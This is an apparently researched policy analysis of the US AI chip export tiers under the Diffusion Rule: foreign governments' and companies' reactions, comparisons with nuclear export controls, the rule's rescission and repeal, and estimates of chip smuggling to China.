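The European Commission objected on the day the Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, its commissioners for technology and trade called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits would also serve American interests. Members of the European Parliament (2025) complained in February that the tiers undermined the single market and the EU's common approach to AI.

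Polish President Andrzej Duda said the United States had put Poland among countries it did not consider the friendliest or most trusted, according to Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025). The founder of a Polish AI company called the ranking perhaps "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II". Poland was hosting American troops and buying American fighter jets at the time.

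The article in Small Wars Journal blames poor communication for much of this anger, and Polish officials' accounts support that. In a news report carried by Froggyweb, deputy digital affairs minister Dariusz Standerski said the Biden administration "was unable to provide us with a specific reason" for Poland's tier. US officials had promised consultations two days after releasing the rule. Standerski later described talks with the Trump administration as "very constructive".

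The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), expected no noticeable short-term effects in Poland but thought the limits could eventually hold back Polish work on advanced models. Standerski complained that public agencies had to plan their purchases years ahead, while a new administration might at any time change the allocations, which ran through 2027.

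Swiss economics minister Guy Parmelin also wanted an explanation. "Are they security concerns? Is it to slow down development in Switzerland?" he asked in Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. Digitec, a Swiss retailer's news site, reported that he also argued the limits would hurt the United States, because Americans use innovations from research at ETH Zurich, a technical university. By April 2025 the Swiss government had hired the Washington firm Akin Gump to help it gain full access to AI chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*.

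CH++, a Swiss group that promotes science and technology, calculated that Switzerland's allocation would cover about 16,500 of the newest chips through 2027. It said the country's 20 largest companies could easily use 60 percent of that. These figures probably overstate the shortage. Spread evenly over 20 companies and three years, 60 percent of the allocation is about 7.9 million TPP per company per year. Each company could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year in small orders, which did not count against the allocation.

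Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, uses 10,752 Nvidia chips. Replacing them with the same number of the newest chips would have taken about 65 percent of Switzerland's allocation, unless the operator obtained approved status. The supercomputing center was considering an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, but the bureau had not set limits for those years, so the center could not know whether it would be able to buy the chips.

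### Israel, India, Singapore and Malaysia

The Israeli parliament's innovation committee held an emergency meeting about the ranking and the country's declining position in AI, according to Ynet's *Left out of the future*. Israel had earlier begun negotiating an AI and quantum computing agreement with the United States that would have covered export restrictions, but the Israeli government fell before signing it. By February 2025, finance ministry officials were discussing what arrangements Israel needed, according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* (2025). Finance minister Bezalel Smotrich later praised the Trump administration for changing its chip policy, Israel National News reported.

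Indian officials said much less in public. Unnamed officials said the government was evaluating the rule's impact, according to The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export* (2025). The information technology ministry reportedly began discussing the rule with other parts of the government.

The limits could have affected large projects planned by Indian companies. Outlook Business cited a one-gigawatt data center that the conglomerate Reliance planned with Nvidia. A site of that size could run several hundred thousand H100s, while the allocation for the whole country was about 50,000. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, noted in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) that companies had other ways to get chips, including approved-operator status. But it worried that the lack of figures beyond 2027 would make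 long-term planning difficult.

Singapore's foreign minister responded mildly in public. Balakrishnan (2025), in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question*, told parliament that Singapore was in the middle tier "in good company with about 150 other countries". He declined to discuss whether the limits were a constraint because that might weaken Singapore's negotiating position, so a mild public statement does not prove that a government was content.

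On the same day, a member of parliament asked what Singapore would have to do to move up. The second minister for trade and industry replied that the United States had not communicated any specific requirements (Tan, 2025, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*). The government planned to work within the rule instead, by making sure American cloud companies could keep operating in Singapore and helping local companies apply for approved status.

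Malaysia's deputy trade minister, Liew Chin Tong, said in January 2025 that Malaysia would wait and see, and that existing data centers would not suffer, according to Bernama's *US AI Chip Export Restrictions Will Not Impact Malaysia’s Existing Data Centres* (2025). A month later he conceded that Malaysia might have difficulty developing AI data centers, according to The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not disrupt data centres* (2025). Liew had good reason to reassure investors, because Malaysia had attracted 114.7 billion ringgit of data-center investment.

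### What the companies stood to lose

Three American companies made the most prominent commercial objections, and all three wanted to sell more chips or computing power abroad.

Nvidia had the most direct interest, with more than 80 percent of the market for the graphics processors used in AI, according to Fortune (2025). It called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. It also objected that the rule would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers, which was misleading because the rule exempted gaming cards for countries outside the bottom tier.

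Microsoft was building data centers in many middle-tier countries and had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, it asked the new administration to keep the security standards for data centers but drop the middle tier and the quantity limits. This would have suited Microsoft, which could afford the guards and audits more easily than a small competitor could and expected to keep most of its computing power in the United States anyway. The limits on middle-tier countries were more likely to restrict its business.

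Microsoft's strongest point was that its customers in middle-tier countries worried they would not be able to buy enough computing power later. The company warned that these customers would look for other suppliers, and called the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". Microsoft was well placed to know its customers' worries, but it did not name any customer that had switched to a Chinese supplier.

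Oracle rents out computing power from data centers around the world, and the rule would have limited where the company could build them and raised its security costs. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Oracle executive vice president Glueck (2025) attacked a leaked draft of the rule before its release. He predicted the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 percent and send the lost business to China.

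A month later, Glueck (2025) wrote in *America Last?* that the leaked draft had 20 countries in its top tier, including Switzerland and Poland, which were removed before publication. If so, the two countries' complaints are easier to understand, because officials had apparently considered them trustworthy a few weeks earlier. When a Swiss newspaper asked Parmelin whether this had happened, he avoided the question. Glueck also noted that Israel was in the same tier as Yemen, and could find no clear standard behind the tiers.

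Some of Glueck's other criticisms were weaker. He calculated that a cloud company would use up its middle-tier share in about three and a half countries, leaving nothing for most of the world. This assumes the company would put the maximum 7 percent in each country, but it could build smaller data centers in many more. He also complained that the industry had no chance to comment. The bureau did invite comments, but only after issuing the rule, so his annoyance was fair.

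### How officials defended the tiers

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy took into account "the desire of our allies to share in the benefits of this technology", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) presented the controls alongside new license exceptions. The administration could therefore answer that most buyers would never reach a limit and that the rest could become approved operators or ask their government to negotiate a larger allocation.

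Officials also disputed that the rule would drive countries to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'* reported that they wanted American technology to spread, but with security standards they would set with companies and foreign governments. On this view, a sale that leaked chips or model weights to China would help China more than a lost sale would.

These are reasonable answers to the companies, but they do not explain why Poland ranked below Ireland. The bureau had given two general criteria for the top tier, covering protection against diversion and the likely use of advanced AI, but it did not publish an assessment of any country that did not qualify.

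### Earlier complaints about nuclear controls

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required the president to seek new terms in existing nuclear agreements. One main aim was a US veto over reprocessing fuel the United States had supplied. Euratom's agreement ran until 1995 and had no such veto, and France, Britain and West Germany had reprocessing plans. The Europeans saw no reason to reopen a deal the United States had already signed. American shipments of enriched uranium to Euratom stopped in April 1978 because it had not agreed to talks, and resumed that summer after it agreed.

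From 1980, US presidents signed a waiver every year to let the trade continue during the talks, and a new agreement took effect only in 1996. The United States gained its consent right but approved reprocessing at European plants in advance, which was much of what the Europeans wanted. The Europeans had strong leverage because they were major customers and were building their own enrichment industry.

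India objected to the whole system. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and asks everyone else to give up such weapons, which Indian governments have always called discriminatory. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister in 1998, published an essay that year titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". The 1978 Act barred fuel for the American-built reactors at Tarapur unless India accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities, and India refused.

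France took over the fuel supply in 1982 under an arrangement that Washington accepted. India later bought large reactors from Russia and built many of its own. Its decades of protest brought it an exception in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the group's usual ban on such trade and India's 123 agreement with the United States took effect. India is still not on Appendix A, however, so it does not receive the same treatment as the countries listed there.

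The Energy Department's 2015 switch drew a much quieter reaction. EnergySolutions, an American nuclear services company, warned that countries with long records of safe nuclear operation would conclude that the United States "now views them as a potential liability". It also feared damage to relations with trading partners.

The Department of Energy replied with its general case for an approved-country list, calling general authorization "an administrative tool" for avoiding unnecessary reviews. This barely addresses the diplomatic objection, because a government that has just lost its status may not care that the department considers the list administrative.

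The department's discussion of country classifications shows no sign of protests from foreign governments, though they may have complained privately. The department described the 26 commenters as industry members and organizations. No one, including American companies with something to sell, commented on the proposal to remove Bangladesh and Peru from the generally authorized destinations.

### Do rankings offend partners?

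The Polish and Swiss statements leave little doubt that a ranking can offend, and they suggest that the offense depends on what a country expected. Poland compared itself with Germany, and Switzerland compared itself with its neighbors. Singapore compared itself with about 150 other countries and did not see its ranking as shameful.

Few governments seem to have objected to keeping chips from China. Poland and Switzerland mainly wanted to know why they were in the wrong group. A government that accepts the purpose of a control may be satisfied with an explanation or a move to a higher group, so its resentment may not last. India's complaint against the nuclear treaty was harder to settle because India rejected the categories themselves.

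### Do offended partners buy from rivals?

The nuclear evidence does not support a simple link between rankings and purchases. The table lists some major decisions to buy reactors and the Part 810 rules that applied at the time.

| Country and year | Supplier chosen | Could a US company share ordinary reactor designs without applying? |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2007 | Westinghouse, a US-based company | No |
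| United Arab Emirates, 2009 | South Korea | No |
| Turkey, 2010 | Russia | Yes |
| Vietnam, 2010 | Russia, though Vietnam dropped the project in 2016 | No |
| Bangladesh, 2011 | Russia | Yes |
| Hungary, 2014 | Russia | Yes |
| Egypt, 2015 | Russia | Yes |
| Kazakhstan, 2025 | Russia | Yes |

Five of the six countries that chose Russia had the more favorable status, while China bought American-designed reactors without it. These are selected cases, so they cannot show that the rules had no effect, but other considerations, such as financing, mattered more. Russia offered Egypt a loan of $25 billion and financed about 90 percent of the Bangladeshi plant, and few American companies could match such terms.

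Pakistan is the best nuclear example for the rule's critics. Western suppliers stopped selling it reactors, and China has since built six there. But Pakistan faced a near-complete refusal, which is very different from having to apply first.

Delay may be a bigger problem than offense. American companies told the Energy Department in the 2015 rulemaking that slow approvals helped their foreign competitors, and the department accepted that the long wait added to their disadvantage. A utility might choose a French reactor because it cannot wait for an American license, even if it takes no offense. Microsoft similarly warned that its customers were worried about future supply.

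The link also depends on whether China has enough good chips to sell. According to Breaking Defense (2025), critics compared the rule with American limits on drone exports, which arguably left the world market to Chinese manufacturers. China could make plenty of good drones, but Swissinfo wrote that no other country came close to the United States in producing the latest generation of AI chips. Even Glueck conceded that Chinese technology "may be inferior for now", though he argued that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

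In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He expected most or all of them to go to customers in China. Even if Huawei had exported all of them and each had matched an H100, the chips would have filled only four countries' allocations under the diffusion rule.

Huawei planned to make many more chips in 2026, but Chinese companies still wanted American ones. In November 2026 the bureau restricted their access to computing power in foreign data centers, which it would have had little reason to do if they could get enough at home. It is therefore doubtful that China could have supplied many middle-tier countries in those two years. The evidence is weaker for later years, and Glueck's point that foreign orders could help pay for Chinese factories to catch up is a serious one.

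Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) reports that Polish industry experts made the same prediction, but this is not evidence of actual purchases. One possible example came from Malaysia in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei chips. Her office withdrew the statement within about a day. By then the Commerce Department had said it would not enforce the diffusion rule, so Malaysia's ranking is unlikely to have prompted the project.

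The critics' prediction is also hard to test because the department never enforced the limits. Buyers had four months of uncertainty, too little time for most governments to change suppliers.

### Would losing some buyers defeat the purpose?

The rule was meant partly to keep the largest AI clusters in the United States and a few allied countries. Even if the ranking had led some buyers to choose Chinese chips, this would not necessarily have undermined that aim, because a Malaysian company, for example, would have been buying weaker chips. It would have undermined the administration's other aim of having the world build on American technology. That loss could have been lasting, because software written for one company's chips often needs work to run on another's.

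Some middle-tier governments also moved closer to American controls in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Malaysia planned tighter rules on Nvidia chips after US pressure. Malaysia later issued an AI chip directive whose categories largely follow the American ones, according to Baker McKenzie. In April, Switzerland adopted new controls meant to match those of its main trading partners, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods* (2025).

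Neither case shows that the tiers worked, because American officials were pressing Malaysia directly about chips going to China, and the Swiss government said it was responding to deadlock in the international export-control groups. But both cases cast some doubt on the claim that a low ranking pushes countries away, since a country that wants American chips has a reason to cooperate even when its ranking annoys it.

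The argument that a low ranking drives buyers to other suppliers is weakest for chips in the short term, because buyers had few alternatives. It is stronger for reactors, which several countries sell, and may become stronger for chips if China's supply improves. Long and unpredictable restrictions would probably give buyers more reason to look for another supplier than the name of their tier would.

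### Why the AI tiers drew more protest than the 2015 nuclear list

The strength of countries' objections seems to have depended more on what they stood to lose than on how many of them were restricted. The countries reclassified in 2015 were buying very little nuclear technology, while Poland and Switzerland already had AI companies, researchers and data centers that relied on American chips. The AI rule also restricted more countries, about 150 compared with the 74 that lost general authorization in 2015. But the number of countries alone does not explain much, because Euratom had only nine members in 1978 and still resisted strongly.

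The AI list was also much more visible. The White House announced it during a boom in AI, and newspapers could name all 18 favored countries in one sentence. The Energy Department's change appeared in a long technical rule that few people outside the nuclear industry had a reason to read.

The diffusion rule also set the same limit of about 50,000 H100s for every middle-tier country, whereas Part 810 does not limit how many reactors a country may have. Opposition politicians and journalists could compare that number with a planned supercomputer or a neighbor's unlimited supply. It also seemed to limit what the country could aim for, even though approved operators could go well above it.

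A country left off Appendix A at least knows that it can negotiate a 123 agreement, although India's case shows that this may not be enough. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, middle-tier governments could negotiate for more chips, but the bureau had not said what a country would have to do to reach the top tier. When Singapore's parliament asked how the country could move up, the minister could not name any requirements.

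## How the AI tiers were withdrawn

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. This gave the governments and companies that had objected to the AI tiers most of what they wanted. The formal repeal took another 18 months. Until then, officials applied different rules from those in the Code of Federal Regulations, which left exporters unsure what the law required.

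### The May 2025 announcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and undermined relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Polish officials had been making a similar objection since January. In another statement, the bureau called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

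Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The same day, the bureau issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's AI chips, on the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and on how companies could guard against diversion. The administration still wanted to limit China's access to chips, but without ranking friendly countries.

The rule had legally taken effect on January 13, and May 15 was only the deadline for complying, so the department needed a new regulation to remove it. The department promised to publish one, along with a replacement, but gave no date. Some news reports treated the rule as already gone. Szkutak (2025), in *Trump administration officially rescinds Biden’s AI diffusion rules*, wrote that the department had "formally rescinded" it. Szkutak expected the replacement to focus on direct negotiations with countries,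 and Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* raised the possibility of a link to tariff talks.

### The Government Accountability Office decision

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO whether the withdrawal was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to reject the rule. The Commerce Department had not sent its announcement to Congress or the GAO.

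GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12, treated the two parts of the announcement separately. The planned rescission was not ready for Congress to review because the department had not yet taken any of the steps needed to repeal the diffusion rule. The decision not to enforce the rule, however, already applied to every exporter, and the department had no further step planned that might change it. GAO concluded that this decision was itself a rule and that the department should have submitted it to Congress.

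The Commerce Department argued that it had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It compared the announcement to the Justice Department's 2018 "zero-tolerance" policy on illegal border crossings, which the GAO had excused from the same requirement. The GAO replied that the Justice Department had only changed how it enforced existing immigration laws, while the Commerce Department had suspended the diffusion rule's licensing and reporting duties for everyone. The Commerce Department had told the GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to describe the policy as an internal matter.

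The line between the two kinds of policy is not always clear. In 2024 the GAO excused the Education Department from submitting a policy that spared student borrowers the usual penalties for missed payments. But those borrowers still owed the money, and the penalties were due to return after a year. The Commerce Department, by contrast, never expected anyone to comply with the diffusion rule.

The decision had little practical effect on the policy. Congress would have needed either President Trump's signature on a resolution reviving a Biden rule or enough votes to override his veto to overturn the policy. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record.

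The decision left it unclear whether exporters could be penalized for past sales. An American company that shipped 20,000 H100s to a Polish buyer without a license in the autumn of 2025, for example, would have followed the department's announced policy but broken a regulation still in force. Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case, which is long enough for another administration to take office. It advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule, although a company that had relied on the announcement would have an obvious defense.

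Baker McKenzie was less worried, writing that the procedural flaw did not change the position of companies exporting under the pre-2025 rules. Its view was probably more realistic, since the bureau could still say in November 2026 that it had never enforced the diffusion rule.

### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

The announcement caused a more serious problem for the license requirement that had applied since November 2023 to chips going to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In January 2025, the diffusion rule moved the part of this requirement covering the most powerful chips into the new worldwide license requirement. When the department stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement four months later, it did not say whether it would still enforce the older one.

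The question became urgent on May 29, 2026, when, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. The memo alleged that Chinese companies could now get the most advanced chips without restriction. The bureau responded two days later, on a Sunday, in what Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) called "a rare weekend release" in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

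The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that the license requirement for these subsidiaries had remained in effect throughout. The requirement was older than the diffusion rule, so the non-enforcement policy had never covered it.

Tech Times, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that administration officials spent that week arguing over whether their own policy had left a gap. Tom's Hardware, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that some Chinese AI companies had legally bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A single source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. Beijing criticized the guidance, but lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026) in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for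 Chinese tech firms?*.

The bureau has the better argument on the text. The worldwide requirement was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and it covered a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary along with every other foreign buyer. But the department had announced, without mentioning any exception, that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. An exporter who read only the announcement could reasonably have thought the whole requirement was suspended.

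The bureau seems to have recognized this, since it allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. Baker McKenzie noted that the bureau did not define the phrase, and read it as some comfort for operators who had obtained chips contrary to the guidance. The confusion never affected the less powerful controlled chips, because the diffusion rule had left the 2023 requirement for them in place.

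### What governed chip exports in the meantime

For other buyers, the bureau went back to the country-based licensing it had used before the diffusion rule. Exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to most countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. They did not need one for Poland, Switzerland, Malaysia or Singapore, so the Polish company that wanted 20,000 H100s for a data center near Warsaw could buy them without a license.

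In the Gulf, large projects depended on negotiations between governments. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both had to meet security and reporting conditions. Each approval covered about 2.1 billion TPP, more than the 1.58 billion that the diffusion rule would have let a national operator install by that time.

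The government also eased its restrictions on chip sales to China. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to Pillsbury. The bureau put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still needed a license for these chips, but officials would consider each application on its merits instead of presuming denial. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips did not qualify.

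This oddly reversed the diffusion rule's ranking. Under that rule, a middle-tier country that had used up its allocation would have faced a policy of denial for further large orders, even of H200s. A year later, US officials could consider an application for the same chip from a company in China case by case.

### Whether the deals amounted to unpublished tiers

During this period, exporters could sell to much of the world without a license, but they needed negotiated approval for large sales in the Gulf and faced the tightest limits on sales to China. This arrangement looks like three tiers again, with Poland now in the top tier.

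The bureau publishes its Country Groups, so the boundaries were public, but the terms for getting an approval were much harder to find out. Under the diffusion rule, Vietnam would have known its allocation through 2027, and its companies could have read the security standards for approved operators. In early 2026, its government could study what the UAE and Saudi Arabia had agreed to, but had no way of knowing whether American officials would accept the same from Vietnam. "Unpublished tiers" is therefore a fair description only for countries that already needed licenses, which Poland, for example, did not.

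Deals have the advantage of letting officials fit the conditions to a particular company and site, which a uniform country allocation does not allow. A deal also favors one country without publicly ranking all the others. But negotiators can demand things unrelated to diversion. The UAE, for example, promised to invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as the ones it was building at home.

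The Commerce Department later drafted a rule that would have made investment in American AI infrastructure a condition for buying advanced chips, but withdrew it in March 2026. The rule would have been expensive for buyers, though they would have known the price in advance.

### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

The bureau formally repealed most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced new license requirements aimed at diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main parts that the bureau removed and kept. Gayed (2026) lists the deletions section by section in an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

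| Part of the diffusion rule | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Worldwide license requirement for advanced chips | Removed |
| License exception for top-tier partners | Removed |
| Small-order exception | Removed |
| Country allocations and limits on approved data-center operators | Removed |
| License requirement for unpublished model weights | Removed |
| Exception for private companies that develop, manufacture or store chips | Kept |
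| US control over chips made abroad with certain US technology, whatever their destination | Kept |

The repeal restored the earlier license requirements for chip exports to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. No earlier control covered model weights, so developers no longer needed a license of this kind to export them.

The control over foreign-made chips is probably the most important provision the bureau kept. With it, the bureau could apply new restrictions to Nvidia chips shipped from Taiwan to almost anywhere. Under the manufacturing exception, companies that assemble and test servers abroad do not need a license for every delivery.

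### Why the nuclear list lasted and the AI tiers did not

The AI tiers were withdrawn after one change of president, while the Energy Department's Appendix A has stayed in force through three since 2015. The difference might be due to their legal basis. A nuclear listing depends on a statutory finding and the State Department's agreement. The AI tiers depended on an interim rule that one agency issued a week before a new president took office.

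A nuclear listing is easier to undo than the AI tiers were. The Secretary of Energy can remove a country with a signature after consulting the other agencies, as Granholm did with Colombia and Egypt. The Commerce Department needed a new regulation to remove the AI tiers and took 18 months to issue it.

The last-minute timing does not explain much about the withdrawal either. Two days after releasing the diffusion rule, the bureau issued another interim rule, which required chip factories to check their customers more carefully. The Trump administration kept that rule, and in November 2026 it made the checks harder to satisfy, according to Morrison Foerster. A late Biden rule could evidently survive if the new administration agreed with its purpose.

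No single agency controls chip policy. The White House had promoted the diffusion rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A president can choose which agencies to involve in a chip rule, but the Atomic Energy Act requires the State Department's agreement under any president. That requirement could slow an administration that wanted to abandon Appendix A, though none has tried to do so.

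A better explanation is that deleting the nuclear list would create more work for exporters, while repealing the AI rule left most of them with less. The Atomic Energy Act requires authorization for nuclear work abroad with or without Appendix A, so if the Energy Department deleted the list, companies would have to apply for each job in Finland, as they already do for India. The Commerce Department had created both the worldwide license requirement for chips and the exceptions to it in the same rule, so repealing the rule removed both.

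An administration that wants to sell more American technology therefore has good reason to keep the nuclear list and drop the AI tiers, and the Trump administration did both. In September 2025, four months after abandoning the tiers, it added the Philippines and Singapore to the nuclear list (Appendix A), relying on nuclear agreements that had taken effect under President Biden.

The tiers were also easy to abandon because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had delayed the compliance date, so the new administration could cancel the rule before companies had organized their business around it. No government is known to have signed a security arrangement under the rule. By contrast, nuclear projects last for decades, and the Energy Department had to give companies time to apply for authorization when it reclassified countries in 2015.

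The November 2026 rule is also an interim rule, and the bureau is accepting comments on it until January 19, 2027. A later administration could repeal it in the same way. But most of it took effect on the day of publication, so by then companies will probably have licenses, contracts and data centers that depend on it.

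## Diversion through third countries

The rule that repealed the AI tiers in November 2026 also required licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of the five is under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried that chips sold there would end up in China, a risk with any control based on destination.

### Why easy destinations attract smugglers

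Smugglers can use a country list to see which countries are easiest to supply, then route goods through them. If exporters need a license to send a chip to China but not to Malaysia, a Chinese buyer can have a company in Malaysia order the chip and send it on to China.

In 2003 Asher Karni, a businessman in Cape Town, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps from the United States. These fast electrical switches break up kidney stones in hospitals, but they can also set off nuclear weapons. American sellers needed a license to send them to Pakistan but not to South Africa, so Karni said they were for a hospital in Soweto and sent the first 66 on to Pakistan. Acting on a tip, US agents had the manufacturer disable the switches before shipping them. Karni later pleaded guilty.

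Besides easy access to chips, smugglers want a relay country with plenty of legitimate trade to hide in and few checks on what leaves. An order for 5,000 H100s from Tarvania, the invented country with one research reactor, would look suspicious even if the seller needed no license. The same order from Malaysia would look normal, because the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Many busy ports in friendly countries have both heavy legitimate trade and few checks, and honest exporters want easy access to the same ports.

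### Promises about nuclear retransfers

US nuclear rules rely heavily on promises about where an export may go next. Under a 123 agreement, a partner promises not to pass on US-supplied material or equipment without US consent, and this promise also covers plutonium that the supplied fuel or reactor produces. If Brazil wanted to send US-supplied fuel to Argentina, the Secretary of Energy could approve the retransfer only with the State Department's agreement, and would have to publish a notice at least 15 days before the approval took effect.

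Reactor designs mostly fall outside these agreements, so the written assurances that the recipient's government gives for a specific authorization usually include a promise not to pass the technology on without US consent.

Under a general authorization, the only new promise is the customer's agreement with the American company to get the department's approval before passing the technology to anyone who could not have received it under the general authorization. A Finnish utility could therefore share an ordinary American reactor design with a Romanian utility without asking, but would need approval to share it with an Indian one.

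For the countries that are easiest to supply, a private contract is the main protection against the spread of a design. If a customer secretly emailed the design to an unlisted country, the American company could sue and the Energy Department could revoke the authorization, but neither could get the design back. Safeguards would help only if the new owner tried to use it to build something.

The NRC's general licenses for nuclear material rely mainly on their small quantity limits instead.

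### The A.Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium-enrichment program, also ran the most damaging known nuclear smuggling network. From the late 1980s until 2003, it sold Iran, North Korea and Libya technology for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Khan had taken the original designs from the Netherlands, where he worked in the 1970s for a contractor to a European enrichment company.

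Dubai was the network's main trading hub. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a businessman there, ordered centrifuge parts from a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, which said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. The company sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. That October, officials diverted a German-owned ship to Italy and found crates of the parts on their way to Libya.

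American country lists could have done little about this. The designs were European, the parts came from factories in several countries, and Scomi did not need American permission to make them. The promises in a 123 agreement cover only what the United States has supplied and anything produced with it.

The network's methods are still relevant, though. Dubai and Malaysia were useful to it because both traded freely with the West and neither had a comprehensive law on exporting sensitive goods. The UAE passed one in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. The UAE later signed a 123 agreement in which it gave up enrichment and reprocessing, and the Energy Department put it on Appendix A in 2015, so a former transshipment point can become an approved destination. Malaysia's problem with chips is harder because its officials have to pick out illegal shipments from a very large legal trade.

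### Estimates of chip smuggling

The largest estimate is from the research organization Epoch AI, whose *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled to China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90 percent confidence. (This unit counts a newer, faster chip as more than one H100.) The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power and more than 13 times the allocation a middle-tier country would have had under the diffusion rule.

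For the low end of the range, Epoch AI added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and press investigations and reached nearly 300,000. The higher figures depend on the amount of undetected smuggling, which is much harder to judge. Even the low end includes allegations that no court has tested, so it could be too high if the allegations in a large case proved false.

In an earlier estimate, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, used a probabilistic model to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). By its figures, those chips could have made up 1 to 30 percent of the computing power that China acquired that year for running finished models.

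Part of the evidence came from a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called this data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers may exaggerate, and two of them may advertise the same chips.

Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have good reason to mislead Malaysian officials but less reason to mislead Chinese ones, since China does not ban the imports. Some of the gap could have innocent explanations. For example, Chinese customs might record a server assembled in Malaysia as Malaysian even if it arrived from Hong Kong and Malaysia had recorded it as an export to Hong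 Kong.

If each H100 in a server cost about $40,000, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 80,000. That is far below Epoch AI's median estimate, but it covers only one route. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether smuggling rose or fell after a particular rule, but they make it unlikely that only a small number of chips were smuggled.

### Prosecutions

American court cases show more about the routes than about the total amount diverted. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in California charged two people whose company had sent shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia and received payments from companies in Hong Kong and China. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip, to China through Malaysia and Thailand, allegedly using a Florida company with "Realtor" in its name.

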